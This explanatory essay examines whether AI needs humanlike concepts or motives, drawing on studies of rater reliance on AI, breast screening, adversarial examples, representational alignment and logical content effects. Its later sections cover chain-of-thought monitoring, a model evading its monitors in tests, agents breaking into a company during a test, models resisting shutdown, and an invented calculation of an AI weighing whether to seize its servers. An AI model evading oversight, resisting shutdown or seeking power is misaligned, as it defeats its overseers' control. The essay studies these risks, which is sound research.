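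Offering alternatives did little to prevent this. On a test of whether a model was lying, Sonnet's preferred answer was sometimes wrong while another of its suggestions was right. In those cases, raters who picked one of the suggestions chose the right one only 11 per cent of the time, even though they didn't know which one Sonnet preferred. Perhaps the reasons it gave for the wrong answer were more persuasive. The other method often left raters with little to do. On questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96 per cent of the smaller answers.

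These comparisons are weaker evidence than a randomised experiment. Shi and colleagues recruited raters for each condition in separate studies and could not establish that they had assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Even so, the results show a risk for developers who choose a checker whose errors differ from the AI's. Showing the checker the AI's answer too early may lead the checker to repeat the AI's errors. This risk was small in Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' study because participants formed an opinion before they saw any advice, whereas Shi and colleagues' raters saw the AI's suggestions first.

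Shi and colleagues also had a computer choose between the unaltered human and AI answers, mostly by comparing how confident each side was. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and partners. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the chosen answers averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better partner alone. Confidence didn't separate right answers from wrong ones well enough. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet, the right one had the higher stated confidence about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Agreement among the human raters was less reliable, at 64 per cent.

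Another promising approach is to have the AI present evidence without a conclusion. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work on fact-checking in which raters relied on an AI more appropriately when it showed them only search results and evidence.

### Breast screening in Sweden

Some of the best evidence that AI can help experts in real practice comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden. Researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to this standard screening or to AI-supported screening, in which an AI program gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. The score determined whether one radiologist or two would read the mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard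 double reading*.

The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so any increase was probably below the researchers' limit of 20 per cent, but the trial can't show that AI support reduced interval cancers.

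Screening with AI support found 80.5 per cent of the cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent for standard screening, a statistically significant difference. In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of the women without cancer, a measure called specificity. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* adds that the radiologists' reading work fell by 44 per cent. The result may not carry over everywhere. The Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* includes remarks to the news agency PTI by Kalyan Sivasailam, who runs a radiology AI company in India. He said that the Swedish programme had standardised equipment and experienced radiologists, whereas India has a patchwork of equipment and no organised national screening.

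MASAI's design leaves a gap in the evidence on the dispute about errors. It compared two ways of organising a clinic and never measured the AI by itself, so it can't establish synergy. The radiologists also saw the program's marks, so nobody knows what they would have found without them. The extra cancers may be ones that radiologists tend to miss and the program tends to catch, but radiologists may also have looked harder at mammograms they knew had high scores.

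*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study with another Swedish-style design that can separate these possibilities. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score passed a set threshold, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. Any cancer discussed only because of the AI was therefore one that both radiologists had not flagged. Reading by two radiologists and the AI did better than conventional reading.

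Old mammograms provide further evidence, because researchers can score them after the outcome is known. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* covers the version of the program that MASAI used. The program gave its highest risk score to 45.0 per cent of interval cancers, which screening had failed to detect, and lower scores to about 13 per cent of the cancers that screening had found. So the program and the original screening each seem to catch some cancers that the other misses.

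The first figure overstates how many of those cancers the program could have helped radiologists find, because far more women get the highest score than have cancer, and some interval cancers are not visible at the time of screening. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* checked 46 interval cancers one by one. Radiologists who looked again, knowing the outcome, saw no sign of cancer in 41 per cent of them. The AI had marked the correct place in 35 per cent and the wrong place in another 24 per cent. A radiologist who followed a wrong mark would have examined the wrong tissue.

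## Whether humanlike concepts and reasoning make an AI more reliable

In 2019, Marcus and Davis concluded that AI could not be trusted until it had some basic human concepts. They thought that much of AI got familiar cases right without understanding what made them right, so nobody could rely on it in new cases. A program that reads mammograms has this weakness if it correctly flags a woman who has cancer but marks healthy tissue as the tumor. The same fault may cause it to miss a cancer on the next mammogram.

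### Common sense and unfamiliar cases

Most AI relied then, as it does now, on deep learning, in which a program learns statistical patterns from a large set of examples. Marcus and Davis accept that this is good enough for some tasks. A program can easily learn to tell pictures of Siamese cats from pictures of the baseball player Derek Jeter. But what it learns doesn't include the fact that there are many Siamese cats and only one Derek Jeter. A person knows this, so she will suspect that a photograph showing two Jeters has been doctored, but not one showing two Siamese cats.

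Open-ended tasks keep producing cases that were not in the training data. According to this argument, a system can handle them only by reasoning from general knowledge. Prospect's reviewer describes a driver approaching a crossing where a mother is talking on her phone while looking after three young children. The driver may never have seen this exact scene, but she slows down because she knows what children are like. Marcus and Davis think this kind of common sense depends on understanding time, space and causality, so they want developers to build that understanding into AI systems from the start.

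Their examples don't all support this diagnosis. In one, Amazon's face recognition system compared 535 members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs and reported 28 matches, all of them false, in more than 13 million comparisons. The mistakes could be serious for those 28 people, but a stricter threshold for declaring a match might have helped the program tell similar faces apart, while a grasp of causality would not have. Their example of Tesla cars that crashed into stopped vehicles while on Autopilot fits better, since anyone who understands what happens when a moving car hits a stationary one would brake.

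### Human competence without human methods

"Humanlike concepts" can mean two things. A machine might have a competence that people have, such as knowing that a glass will shatter on tiles but probably not on carpet. Or it might achieve that competence the way people do, with concepts organised like ours. A machine can be reliable without this second kind of likeness. For example, a calculator adds more reliably than an accountant, and people accept that it uses a different method.

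The argument about unfamiliar cases requires only that AI handle them competently, and Marcus seems to agree. He writes on his Substack that AI should not copy the human mind in every detail, because human memory is shaky and people favour evidence for what they already believe. But he insists that a system must maintain a model of the world, since he thinks nothing can reason reliably without one. Marcus (2020) defines "robust" AI by comparison with an ordinary adult, who can apply what she learns in one context to another. He uses the adult as a standard of performance, which a machine could meet by any method that works.

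The argument supports the strong form of the claim only if human competence requires human concepts, or at least concepts that developers build in. Large language models are a test of this because they learn mainly from text. In 2019, Marcus and Davis searched Google for "Did George Washington own a computer?" and found no correct answer in the first ten results. They also wrote that no existing AI could properly understand how the shape of an object, such as a cheese grater, relates to its function. A present-day chatbot can answer the Washington question and explain the grater, but this is weak evidence of understanding because Marcus and Davis published both examples years ago, and they may be in the chatbot's training text.

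OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra reports that, with the right tools, Astra can find previously unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. No training text can have described a flaw that nobody knew about, so Astra must have some ability to work out how a program will behave in new circumstances. But this is a company's account of its own product, and problems in software are unusually convenient to solve because the solver can run the program and see what happens. The result is little evidence of how a household robot would behave around a toddler. Zhou and colleagues also found that older models' skill at hard problems didn't guarantee skill at easy ones.

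Marcus and Davis therefore seem right that an open-ended task requires competence in new cases, but they were too confident about how machines would have to acquire it. Still, if we knew that a machine sorted the world into roughly the same concepts as we do, we might have some reason to expect it to behave sensibly in cases nobody had tested. Most research on whether this inference holds concerns programs that recognise images.

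### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model fail. One is the picture of a puppy that AI identified as an ostrich after invisible changes to its pixels. Prospect also describes pictures that look to us like random pixels but AI identifies as an armadillo or a peacock.

A toy classifier shows how changes too small to see can have a large effect. Suppose it represents a picture as 150,000 brightness values between 0 and 1, multiplies each value by a weight, and adds up the results to get an "ostrich score". The weights have an average size of 0.01. If someone shifts every value by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the score, each shift adds 0.0001 on average, and together they add 15. A person looking at the picture would not notice the change. Real classifiers are more complicated than this sum, but they also combine a very large number of small signals.

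Adversarial examples are good evidence that a classifier uses features people don't use, since the change that turned the puppy into an ostrich didn't affect anything a person looks for in a puppy. Such features may still be useful. An invisible pattern might be a good sign of a puppy in ordinary photographs, just as a hospital's font may have helped the COVID-19 tools on the scans their developers had collected. But the pattern may stop being a good sign when the pictures come from somewhere else, and a user who can't see the pattern won't notice.

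Few people will ever face an attacker who alters their images. ImageNet-A is a more everyday test, made up of unaltered photographs that models tend to get wrong and people find easier. A model that does well on it copes better with odd photographs, but it could still be easy to fool deliberately.

### Changing how a model organises its concepts

If non-human features make a model fragile, more humanlike ones might make it more robust. Researchers can test this by changing a model's representational alignment, which is how closely the similarities it represents between things match those people perceive. They usually measure it with an odd-one-out task. A person picks which of three pictures is least like the others, which makes the remaining two the most similar pair. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a cat and a starfish.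 Most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat because they give more weight to superficial features such as background colour and texture.

Which two objects people pair can depend on the third. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) suggests that people might pair a tomato with milk, since both are food, if the third object is a table, but perhaps not if it is wine. Its collection of judgements covers 1,854 kinds of object, which form more than a billion possible triplets, so people have judged only a small fraction of them. People also disagree with each other, so even a perfect model could match their choices only about 67 per cent of the time, according to *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022).

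Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, which Nature published in 2025, used such judgements to change existing vision models:

1. They began with a large model that turns each picture into a list of numbers, *x*. Without altering the model itself, they learned a transformation, *x*′ = *Wx* + *b*, that made similarities between the new lists match people's choices, including how divided people were. This "teacher" then agreed with people 62 per cent of the time, up from 44 per cent. Guessing would give 33 per cent.
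2. The teacher sorted a large photograph collection into clusters. The researchers drew ten million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and recorded how strongly the teacher favoured each pair as the most similar.
3. They trained other models, the "students", to match the teacher's preferences, with a penalty for moving too far from their original settings.

In the last step, training reduces the sum of *p* log(*p*/*q*) over the three possible pairs, where *p* is the teacher's probability that a pair is the most similar and *q* is the student's. The sum is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. As an invented example, suppose the teacher's probabilities are 0.8 for the fox and the cat and 0.1 for each pair that includes the starfish. If the student's are 0.2 for fox and cat, 0.7 for fox and starfish, and 0.1 for cat and starfish, the sum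 is 0.91. If training changes the student's probabilities to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the sum falls to 0.04.

The training reorganised the students' concepts as intended. Before it, one ordinary classifier placed pictures of lizards close to pictures of some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Afterwards, it placed them close to other animals. The researchers also collected new judgements from 473 people and compared them with the students' choices. When shown three very different things, the students chose the same odd one out as the majority of people in 35 to 57 per cent of triplets before training and 66 to 69 per cent afterwards. An individual person agreed with the majority 62 per cent of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, reached 61 per cent without this training, so its general training had already brought it close to the level of a typical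 person on these questions.

The students also became more reliable. When they had to learn a new category from a single labelled picture, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of model and task. In another set of tests, a model learned "dog" from some breeds, such as Dalmatians, and then had to recognise others, such as poodles. Every type of model improved. On ImageNet-A, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. These are the kind of unfamiliar cases that worried Marcus and Davis, though all of them are pictures of recognisable things. The method built in no concepts by hand and gave the models no explicit hierarchy of categories.

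It is less clear how much of the improvement came from human judgements. Muttenthaler and colleagues repeated the process with a teacher that had not been trained on those judgements. Its students still gained most of the improvement in learning from a single picture, so most of that gain came from imitating a strong model. The human judgements added a small but statistically significant amount, with better results in 80 of 110 comparisons. They may have mattered more for recognising new breeds, because even the model the teacher was built on improved on those tests when it was trained on the human-aligned data.

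More human data was not always better. When the researchers trained student models directly on people's choices, without a teacher model, the students almost always became worse at learning from a single picture than they were before any training. A newer and stronger model also gained little on the harder versions of the main photograph test, and sometimes lost accuracy. The benefit may therefore shrink as models improve by other means.

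### When partial alignment does worst

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, predicted that a model with middling alignment would learn more slowly from a few examples than one with either high or low alignment. Their theory imagines a teacher, Alice, who can see a new object, and a student, Bob, who can't. Alice helps Bob place it by answering questions such as "Is it more like a cat than a lorry?" Bob has to interpret her answers using his own sense of what is similar to what. On a share *ε* of questions, his sense is the reverse of hers, so her answer misleads him. The useful information in each answer, in bits, is

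*C* = 1 + *ε* log₂ *ε* + (1 − *ε*) log₂(1 − *ε*)

and the number of answers he needs is proportional to 1/*C*.

| Questions on which Bob's sense is reversed | Useful information per answer | Answers needed for one useful bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

If Bob's sense is nearly always the reverse of Alice's, he can flip every answer and learn as quickly as someone who nearly always agrees with her. But if it is reversed only half the time, he can't tell which answers to flip.

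Sucholutsky and Griffiths then compared 491 vision models with more than 425,000 human similarity judgements. The table shows the average accuracy of the five most aligned models, the five closest to average alignment and the five least aligned, according to one of the study's three measures of alignment.

| Test | Most aligned | Closest to average | Least aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that fool models (ImageNet-A) | 60% | 10% | 31% |
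| Paintings, toys and statues of familiar things | 62% | 39% | 51% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48% | 27% | 38% |

Learning from a few examples followed the same pattern. But comparing groups of five models exaggerates the effect. Across all 491 models, the correlation between accuracy on these three tests and distance from average alignment was only 0.17 to 0.24 after controlling for accuracy on ordinary photographs.

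The data also fit the theory less neatly than the table suggests. In the theory, the worst student disagrees with the teacher half the time, but the middle group in the experiment was the five models closest to the average, whatever that was. A model whose concepts had nothing to do with ours would agree with us about half the time by chance, so according to the theory it should do worst. The least aligned models may have done well for a different reason. Every model in the BEiT family, for instance, had very low alignment but learned well from a few examples, perhaps because its training taught it something useful that people's similarity judgements don't capture.

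Even if the theory is wrong, a developer who makes a very unhuman model slightly more humanlike can't assume that it will become more reliable. Sucholutsky and Griffiths suggest that where high alignment is impractical, developers may get better results by not pursuing alignment at all. They conclude that high alignment is often sufficient for robustness but not necessary. Even "sufficient" may be too strong, because the evidence is a correlation across models that also differ in size, design and training.

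Sucholutsky and Griffiths introduce alignment with the example of a sixteenth-century alchemist and a modern chemist, who would struggle to learn from the same experiment because they think about substances so differently. Both are human, but the chemist learns more because her concepts fit how substances behave. Sucholutsky and Griffiths accordingly say that in fields such as protein folding and drug design, where human intuitions are little help, developers should align models with physical and mathematical laws instead.

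### Human faults in logic

Human concepts can also lead a machine to make human mistakes. Psychologists have long known that people judge an argument's logic partly by whether they believe its conclusion, one of a group of biases called "content effects". *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of an argument that people often call valid: all students read, and some people who read also write essays, so some students write essays. People are much less likely to accept that all students read, and some people who read are professors, so some students are professors. The two arguments have the same form, and neither is valid, because the readers who write essays might not include any students.

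Lampinen and colleagues gave logic problems to people and to five language models, including GPT-3.5. Both the people and the models were more accurate when the believable answer was also the logical one. The problems that people found hard also tended to be hard for the models.

Another problem used four cards showing D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Checking the rule requires turning over the D and the 7, because a D behind the 7 would break it. Many people turn over the 3 instead of the 7. They do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show a beer, a soda and the ages 25 and 16. In the experiment, people and three of the models did significantly better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones.

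Newer models have the same fault, but they can largely overcome it. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten models on arguments that were valid or invalid and had true or false conclusions. They measured the content effect as

CE = ½[(*A*valid,true − *A*valid,false) + (*A*invalid,false − *A*invalid,true)]

where each *A* is the model's accuracy on one kind of argument. CE is 0 if the truth of the conclusion makes no difference and 1 if it decides every answer. When Qwen2.5-32B answered immediately, it was right on 100 per cent of valid arguments with true conclusions but only 61 per cent of those with false ones. For invalid arguments, it was right on 98 per cent with false conclusions and 67.5 per cent with true ones. Its CE was therefore about ½(0.39 + 0.31), or 0.35.

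| Model | Accuracy, immediate answer | CE | Accuracy, written reasoning first | CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82% | 0.348 | 95% | 0.096 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 0.213 | 97% | 0.014 |

Bertolazzi and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity. They averaged a model's activity over the arguments it called valid, did the same for those it called invalid, and used the difference as a direction representing "valid". They found a direction for "true" in the same way. The two directions were similar, and pushing a model's activity along the "true" direction could change whether it called an argument valid. Separating the directions reduced the bias and improved accuracy. Developers can therefore find a humanlike confusion in a model and partly remove it, which is harder to do in a person.

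SemEval-2026 Task 11, a research competition, scored programs on accuracy and on how much an argument's content swayed them. Two entries try to make a program's reasoning more reliable by making it less humanlike. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) says there is still no simple and effective way to separate content from logic, especially across languages. Its system reduces an argument to its bare structure before judging it. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a system that translates each argument into formal logic and passes it to Prover9, a program that searches for proofs. Prover9 has no beliefs about an argument's subject that could bias its result.

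Written reasoning is more ambiguous, because a model that uses it may be imitating people at their most careful. It reduced the influence of belief on the Qwen models' answers, but thinking for longer may help people too. In Lampinen and colleagues' card experiment, participants who took longer were more accurate.

### Readable reasoning

A machine's reasoning can be easy to check without being humanlike. Few people use formal logic to think about students and professors, but a logician can verify each line of a formal proof. A radiologist's hunch is human, but nobody else can inspect it. Someone who supervises an AI needs to be able to read its reasoning, whether or not it resembles her own.

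A reasoning model writes out text, called its chain of thought, before it answers. A person or another program can search this text for signs of a mistake or a harmful plan before the model acts. Korbak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argued that this is a valuable but fragile way to monitor AI. Gizmodo reports that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote the paper, and that OpenAI credits such monitoring with helping it reduce misbehaviour in its models. The method works only while models write down the reasoning that matters, and a change in how developers build or train them could stop them from doing so.

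A chain of thought is "faithful" if it reflects the process that produced the answer. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that the same models gave less biased answers when they wrote out their reasoning, which suggests that the text affects the answer. But text can help a model without being a full account of how it reached its answer. A loan program might write a sensible explanation about an applicant's income when her postcode had determined the decision. Its reasoning would be readable and humanlike, but it would mislead anyone who relied on it.

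In September 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests, it sometimes succeeded in evading its monitors when instructed to. OpenAI stressed that its findings came largely from such tests, which show what a model can do when instructed, not how often it would do so unprompted. The company found no evidence that Astra hid coded reasoning in ordinary-looking text.

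OpenAI also said that Astra behaved better than Sol, receiving about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks. But if the flags depended on reading the chain of thought, some of the drop could have come from Astra's chain of thought revealing less. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

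Astra uses "looped Transformers", a design that passes data through the same layers of the network several times, so a model can do more of its work without writing anything down. Fortune (2026) reports that some outside experts worried more about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer follow any of a model's reasoning. They didn't necessarily think it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. A model could meet such a standard while reasoning quite unlike a person, provided that it left a truthful record that people could follow.

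## Whether a safe AI needs humanlike motives

A truthful record of an AI's reasoning would help people catch it planning something harmful, but it would be better if the AI had no such plans. Several writers doubt that we can count on an AI not to form them if its motives are very unlike ours. They worry mainly about systems that are far more capable than a loan program, could act on their own for long periods and might not let anyone correct them. Such a system need not have feelings to "want" something. In this debate, an AI wants an outcome if it keeps steering events towards it despite obstacles.

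### The argument from strange drives

The best-known argument for this worry comes from Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book. Carlsmith reconstructs it roughly as follows:

1. Anything like today's training methods will give an AI a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high scores in training.
2. What an AI with such drives would most want is a world that people would consider almost worthless.
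3. A superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than any human, could take over the world and get what it most wants.
4. If developers build superintelligent AI with such methods, it will therefore take over and create a world that is almost worthless to us.

Yudkowsky and Soares support the first premise by comparing training with natural selection. Selection favoured people who left many descendants, but it gave them a taste for sex and rich food. Those tastes worked well enough until people invented condoms and ice cream. Training likewise rewards behaviour, whatever drive produces it. In an invented example, an AI trained to be helpful might develop a drive to receive thanks. It would seem helpful as long as it had to earn thanks from real users. If it controlled the world's computers, it might prefer to generate endless thank-you messages without any users.

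They also argue that if an AI has many drives, at least one is probably impossible to satisfy fully, so the AI could always do slightly better with a little more matter and energy.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody should build superintelligent AI with anything like current methods, not that AI should be made more humanlike. Humanlike motives might not solve the problem they describe. Carlsmith sees their argument as a version of an older one, that an AI's values must be exactly right because even a small error becomes disastrous when a superintelligence pursues those values as hard as it can. He points out that the usual reasons for believing this also apply to small differences between two people. If the older argument is sound, a superintelligence with one person's values could be disastrous for another person.

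"Humanlike motives" can mean aims that people have or aims built from human concepts. Carlsmith uses the phrase in the second sense, so an AI that wanted to fill the universe with paperclips would have humanlike motives if it meant the same thing by "paperclip" as we do.

### Whether training produces strange drives

Carlsmith published his reply in November 2025, shortly before he started work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Anthropic has a stake in the view that developers can make powerful AI safe. Carlsmith wrote that he was speaking only for himself and that the company's communications staff had not reviewed the essay.

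Carlsmith doubts the first premise. Natural selection could not have made our ancestors want to spread their genes, because they had no concept of a gene. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing before developers start to shape their behaviour, so they already have a concept of honesty that training can work with. A model may have the concept without caring about honesty, but he thinks that having it so early makes it more likely to shape what the model ends up wanting. Developers can also test models for strange drives, which no one did for early humans. A tester who offered early humans sex without children would soon have learned that they didn't value reproduction for its own sake.

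He also thinks that pessimists use evidence unevenly. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, behaved bizarrely in 2023, they took it as a sign that AI is hard to make safe. He argues that they should also take the scarcity of similar cases since then as some evidence that it is easier than they thought. A commenter on the essay replied that good behaviour is weak evidence, because an AI that cared only about reward would also behave well for as long as it could not escape human control. This reply is fair if the AI understands its situation and can plan around it. It is less convincing for a model that is merely odd, since unplanned oddness should show up in testing.

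Carlsmith finds the first premise plausible. A model's reasoning in transcripts from tests by OpenAI and Apollo Research gave him a creepy sense of a "strange, alien mind", although he considers it an open question how to interpret the transcripts.

### An AI that follows instructions

Carlsmith mainly replies that strange drives don't have to lead to disaster. The argument for disaster assumes an AI that pursues some long-term outcome as hard as it can. Yudkowsky calls an AI "sovereign" if its values are so good that people could safely let it do this without ever correcting it. Carlsmith agrees that current methods can't produce one, but he doesn't think developers should try. Even a sovereign AI with perfect values would take over the world, though it would then rule well. He wants an AI that follows instructions and rejects "rogue" actions, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power,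 which is usually called a "corrigible" AI.

To predict whether an AI will go rogue, Carlsmith considers four things: how much it wants the power it could gain (ambition), how content it is with its best legitimate option (satisfaction), how averse it is to the rogue act itself (inhibition), and how much it fears a failed attempt (failure aversion). Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI would be 10 units better off if it seized control of its company's servers and 5 units worse off if it tried and failed. It also counts the necessary deceit as a cost of 2. If its chance of success is 30 per cent, the attempt is worth

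0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 − 2 = −2.5

so it carries on working. If success is certain, the attempt is worth 10 − 2 = 8, and it goes ahead. A more contented AI would have less to gain, so the 10 would be smaller.

Yudkowsky and Soares's point about insatiable drives shows only that an AI would probably have some ambition. To conclude that it would attempt a takeover, they also need to assume that a takeover would have almost no downside for it. Carlsmith thinks this is a bad assumption, especially for AIs of intermediate capability, because people could still block many of their routes to power. He cares most about these AIs because he hopes they will help researchers make later ones safe.

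The inhibition he has in mind applies to actions rather than outcomes. An honest person won't lie today, even if she foresees that telling the truth will lead her to tell five lies next week. She isn't trying to minimise the number of lies. Similarly, a corrigible AI would let people switch it off, even though it would then never follow another instruction. An AI that tried to follow as many instructions as possible over its lifetime would have a reason to resist.

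Companies will still want AIs that pursue long-term goals, such as making money over ten years. Carlsmith wants an AI to pursue such goals only because its instructions say so. The AI wouldn't care about the money for its own sake, and it would stop when told to.

### Cats and "schmonesty"

Carlsmith compares a corrigible AI to an image classifier. Classifiers don't see cats as we do, which is why adversarial examples fool them, yet they recognise cats in most new photographs. He considers two tasks for an AI. The first is to look through a set of pictures and choose one that contains a cat. The second is to look through a set of possible actions and choose one that fits a common-sense reading of its instructions. If training on accurate examples makes an AI reliable enough at the first task, he sees no reason in principle why it couldn't do the same for the second, as long as the AI isn't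 deceiving its trainers.

Producing the most catlike image possible pushes an AI's concept of a cat to an extreme, where a small flaw could matter a great deal. A sovereign AI would push its values to a similar extreme when it reshaped the world to fit them. A corrigible AI would use its concept of a rogue action mainly to filter its options, so the concept would only need to pick out the dangerous options the AI actually encounters.

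Carlsmith makes the same point about motives by imagining an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in certain other cases. Suppose, to fill in his example, that schmonesty permits false statements about the weather on Mars. The AI would be unreliable on that subject, but it would still refuse to lie to its supervisors to gain power. People's ideas of honesty differ a little too, and we don't usually conclude that one of those people must be dangerous.

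So strange motives are catastrophic only if they produce bad behaviour in situations the AI actually encounters, and only if that behaviour involves seizing power rather than, say, talking nonsense. Carlsmith says Yudkowsky and Soares don't do enough to show that either would happen. They have argued that a superintelligence optimising for slightly wrong values would ruin the future, but he knows of no comparable argument that a slightly wrong version of corrigibility would lead an AI to seize power.

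The classifier analogy is much better evidence that a strange system can be reliable than that a powerful AI would be reliable enough. Getting 999 photographs in 1,000 right is excellent for a classifier, but an AI that turns down 999 in 1,000 chances to seize power may not be good enough. Carlsmith accepts that the AI would have to meet a far higher standard. He also accepts that an AI with strange goals might pretend to be obedient until it had a real chance of power, whereas nobody worries that an image classifier is pretending to recognise cats.

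Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a superintelligence would constantly face situations unlike its training because it would have more options. Carlsmith replies that developers might be able to make an AI more capable only while it had no dangerous options, then test it thoroughly at that level before giving it more responsibility. They could also keep checking a random sample of its work, so that it could never tell which tasks they would check. This seems sensible, but it requires developers to be patient and to have some way of judging work that may be beyond their own abilities.

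### What Carlsmith concedes

Making an AI corrigible would be difficult even if it understood every instruction as a person would. If its owner tells it to make as much money as possible without lying, it may look for a harmful plan that involves no lies. Researchers call this the "nearest unblocked neighbour" problem. If the owner forbids more actions, the AI may just look for a harmful plan that the longer list doesn't cover. Carlsmith points out that the classic argument for expecting AI takeover applies even to an AI with ideal human virtues, since it might find an honest and law-abiding way to take over.

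Developers also have to decide how much weight to give a rule. If the rule against lying has too little weight, the AI will break it when enough power is at stake. If the rule has unlimited weight, the AI may focus so much on the tiny chance that something it says will turn out to be false that it stops being useful.

The reader who commented on Carlsmith's essay doubted that an AI would internalize rules of this kind at all. People often follow norms because of how they want to see themselves, but the reader expected current training to aim an AI mainly at getting results and to instill the rules only superficially, so that a clever enough AI would find ways around them.

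Carlsmith concedes that strange motives make it harder to predict what an AI will do and to rule out that it is only pretending to be safe. If we knew that an AI thought about honesty just as we do, we would be more confident about how it would behave in a new situation. He calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives to refuse power. He is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that this could work, but he shares their alarm at having to try it. If developers must rely on such AIs for a while, he wants the AIs to help find a better method quickly.

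His next essay, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, further limits how much strangeness he can accept. He expects AIs to face decisions very unlike the ones people are used to, so even if they use concepts such as "honest" and "harmless", someone will have to work out how those concepts apply. For example, if an AI runs as 1,000 copies and one makes a promise, do the other 999 have to keep it? An AI could agree with us about every ordinary promise and still extend the idea to cases like this in a way we would reject.

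### What AI agents have wanted so far

Carlsmith also remarked in 2025 that nobody had yet seen an especially worrying case of an AI going rogue to pursue strange goals, though he warned that this could change quickly. Models had deceived people and resisted shutdown in tests, but mostly for reasons that people could understand, such as finishing a task or being helpful. Some may also have come to value their own survival or power.

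The serious incidents of 2026 don't clearly contradict him. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July, the evaluation organisation METR concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test was scored.

An easily understood motive can still lead to a break-in, so familiar motives are not much of a safeguard. A narrow, odd motive might even be easier to accommodate than a human one. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* argues that many unintended motives may take very few resources to satisfy. If an AI wants only a high score from a grader, its developers could give it one whenever they haven't caught it behaving dangerously. In Carlsmith's terms, this would increase its satisfaction. A person who wanted to run the company would be much harder to satisfy.

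### The case for a humanlike character

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character and values the company wants Claude to have, is the fullest argument by a developer for giving an AI some humanlike motives. Anthropic mostly prefers cultivating good values and judgement in a model to giving it clear rules. It expects Claude to reason with human concepts by default because Claude learned from human text, and it thinks some humanlike qualities may be desirable in their own right. The company is also wary of moving further from humanlike minds than it has to, because people have long experience of them and very little of alien ones.

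This is the weak form of the claim about motives, because it doesn't say that an alien mind must be dangerous.

Anthropic's researchers have also proposed an explanation of why the company's models seem human. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a language model first learns to simulate many characters, both real and fictional, because this helps it predict text. Later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant that users talk to. The paper compares the underlying model to an author or actor who could play many other parts. Anthropic's short summary of the idea mentions that Claude once promised to deliver snacks to the company's staff in person, wearing a blazer and tie. Nobody would deliberately train an AI to say this, but a character drawn from human writing might well say it.

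If the theory is right, training a model in one area can affect its behaviour elsewhere, because each lesson is also evidence about which character it should play. For example, training a model to write insecure computer code may make it more like a character who would do that, and so more malicious in general. Marks and colleagues therefore recommend that developers think about a model's psychology in human terms and include stories about admirable AIs in its training data.

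The theory suggests that the character is less likely to have strange drives, but an actor who plays an honest doctor need not be honest. The model's safety also depends on whether the "actor" has aims of its own, and the assistant's good behavior doesn't show whether it does. Developers don't fully control the character either. *Persona vectors*, a paper from Anthropic, acknowledges that shaping a model's traits was "more of an art than a science". It gives the example of xAI's chatbot Grok, which sometimes called itself "MechaHitler" for a short time.

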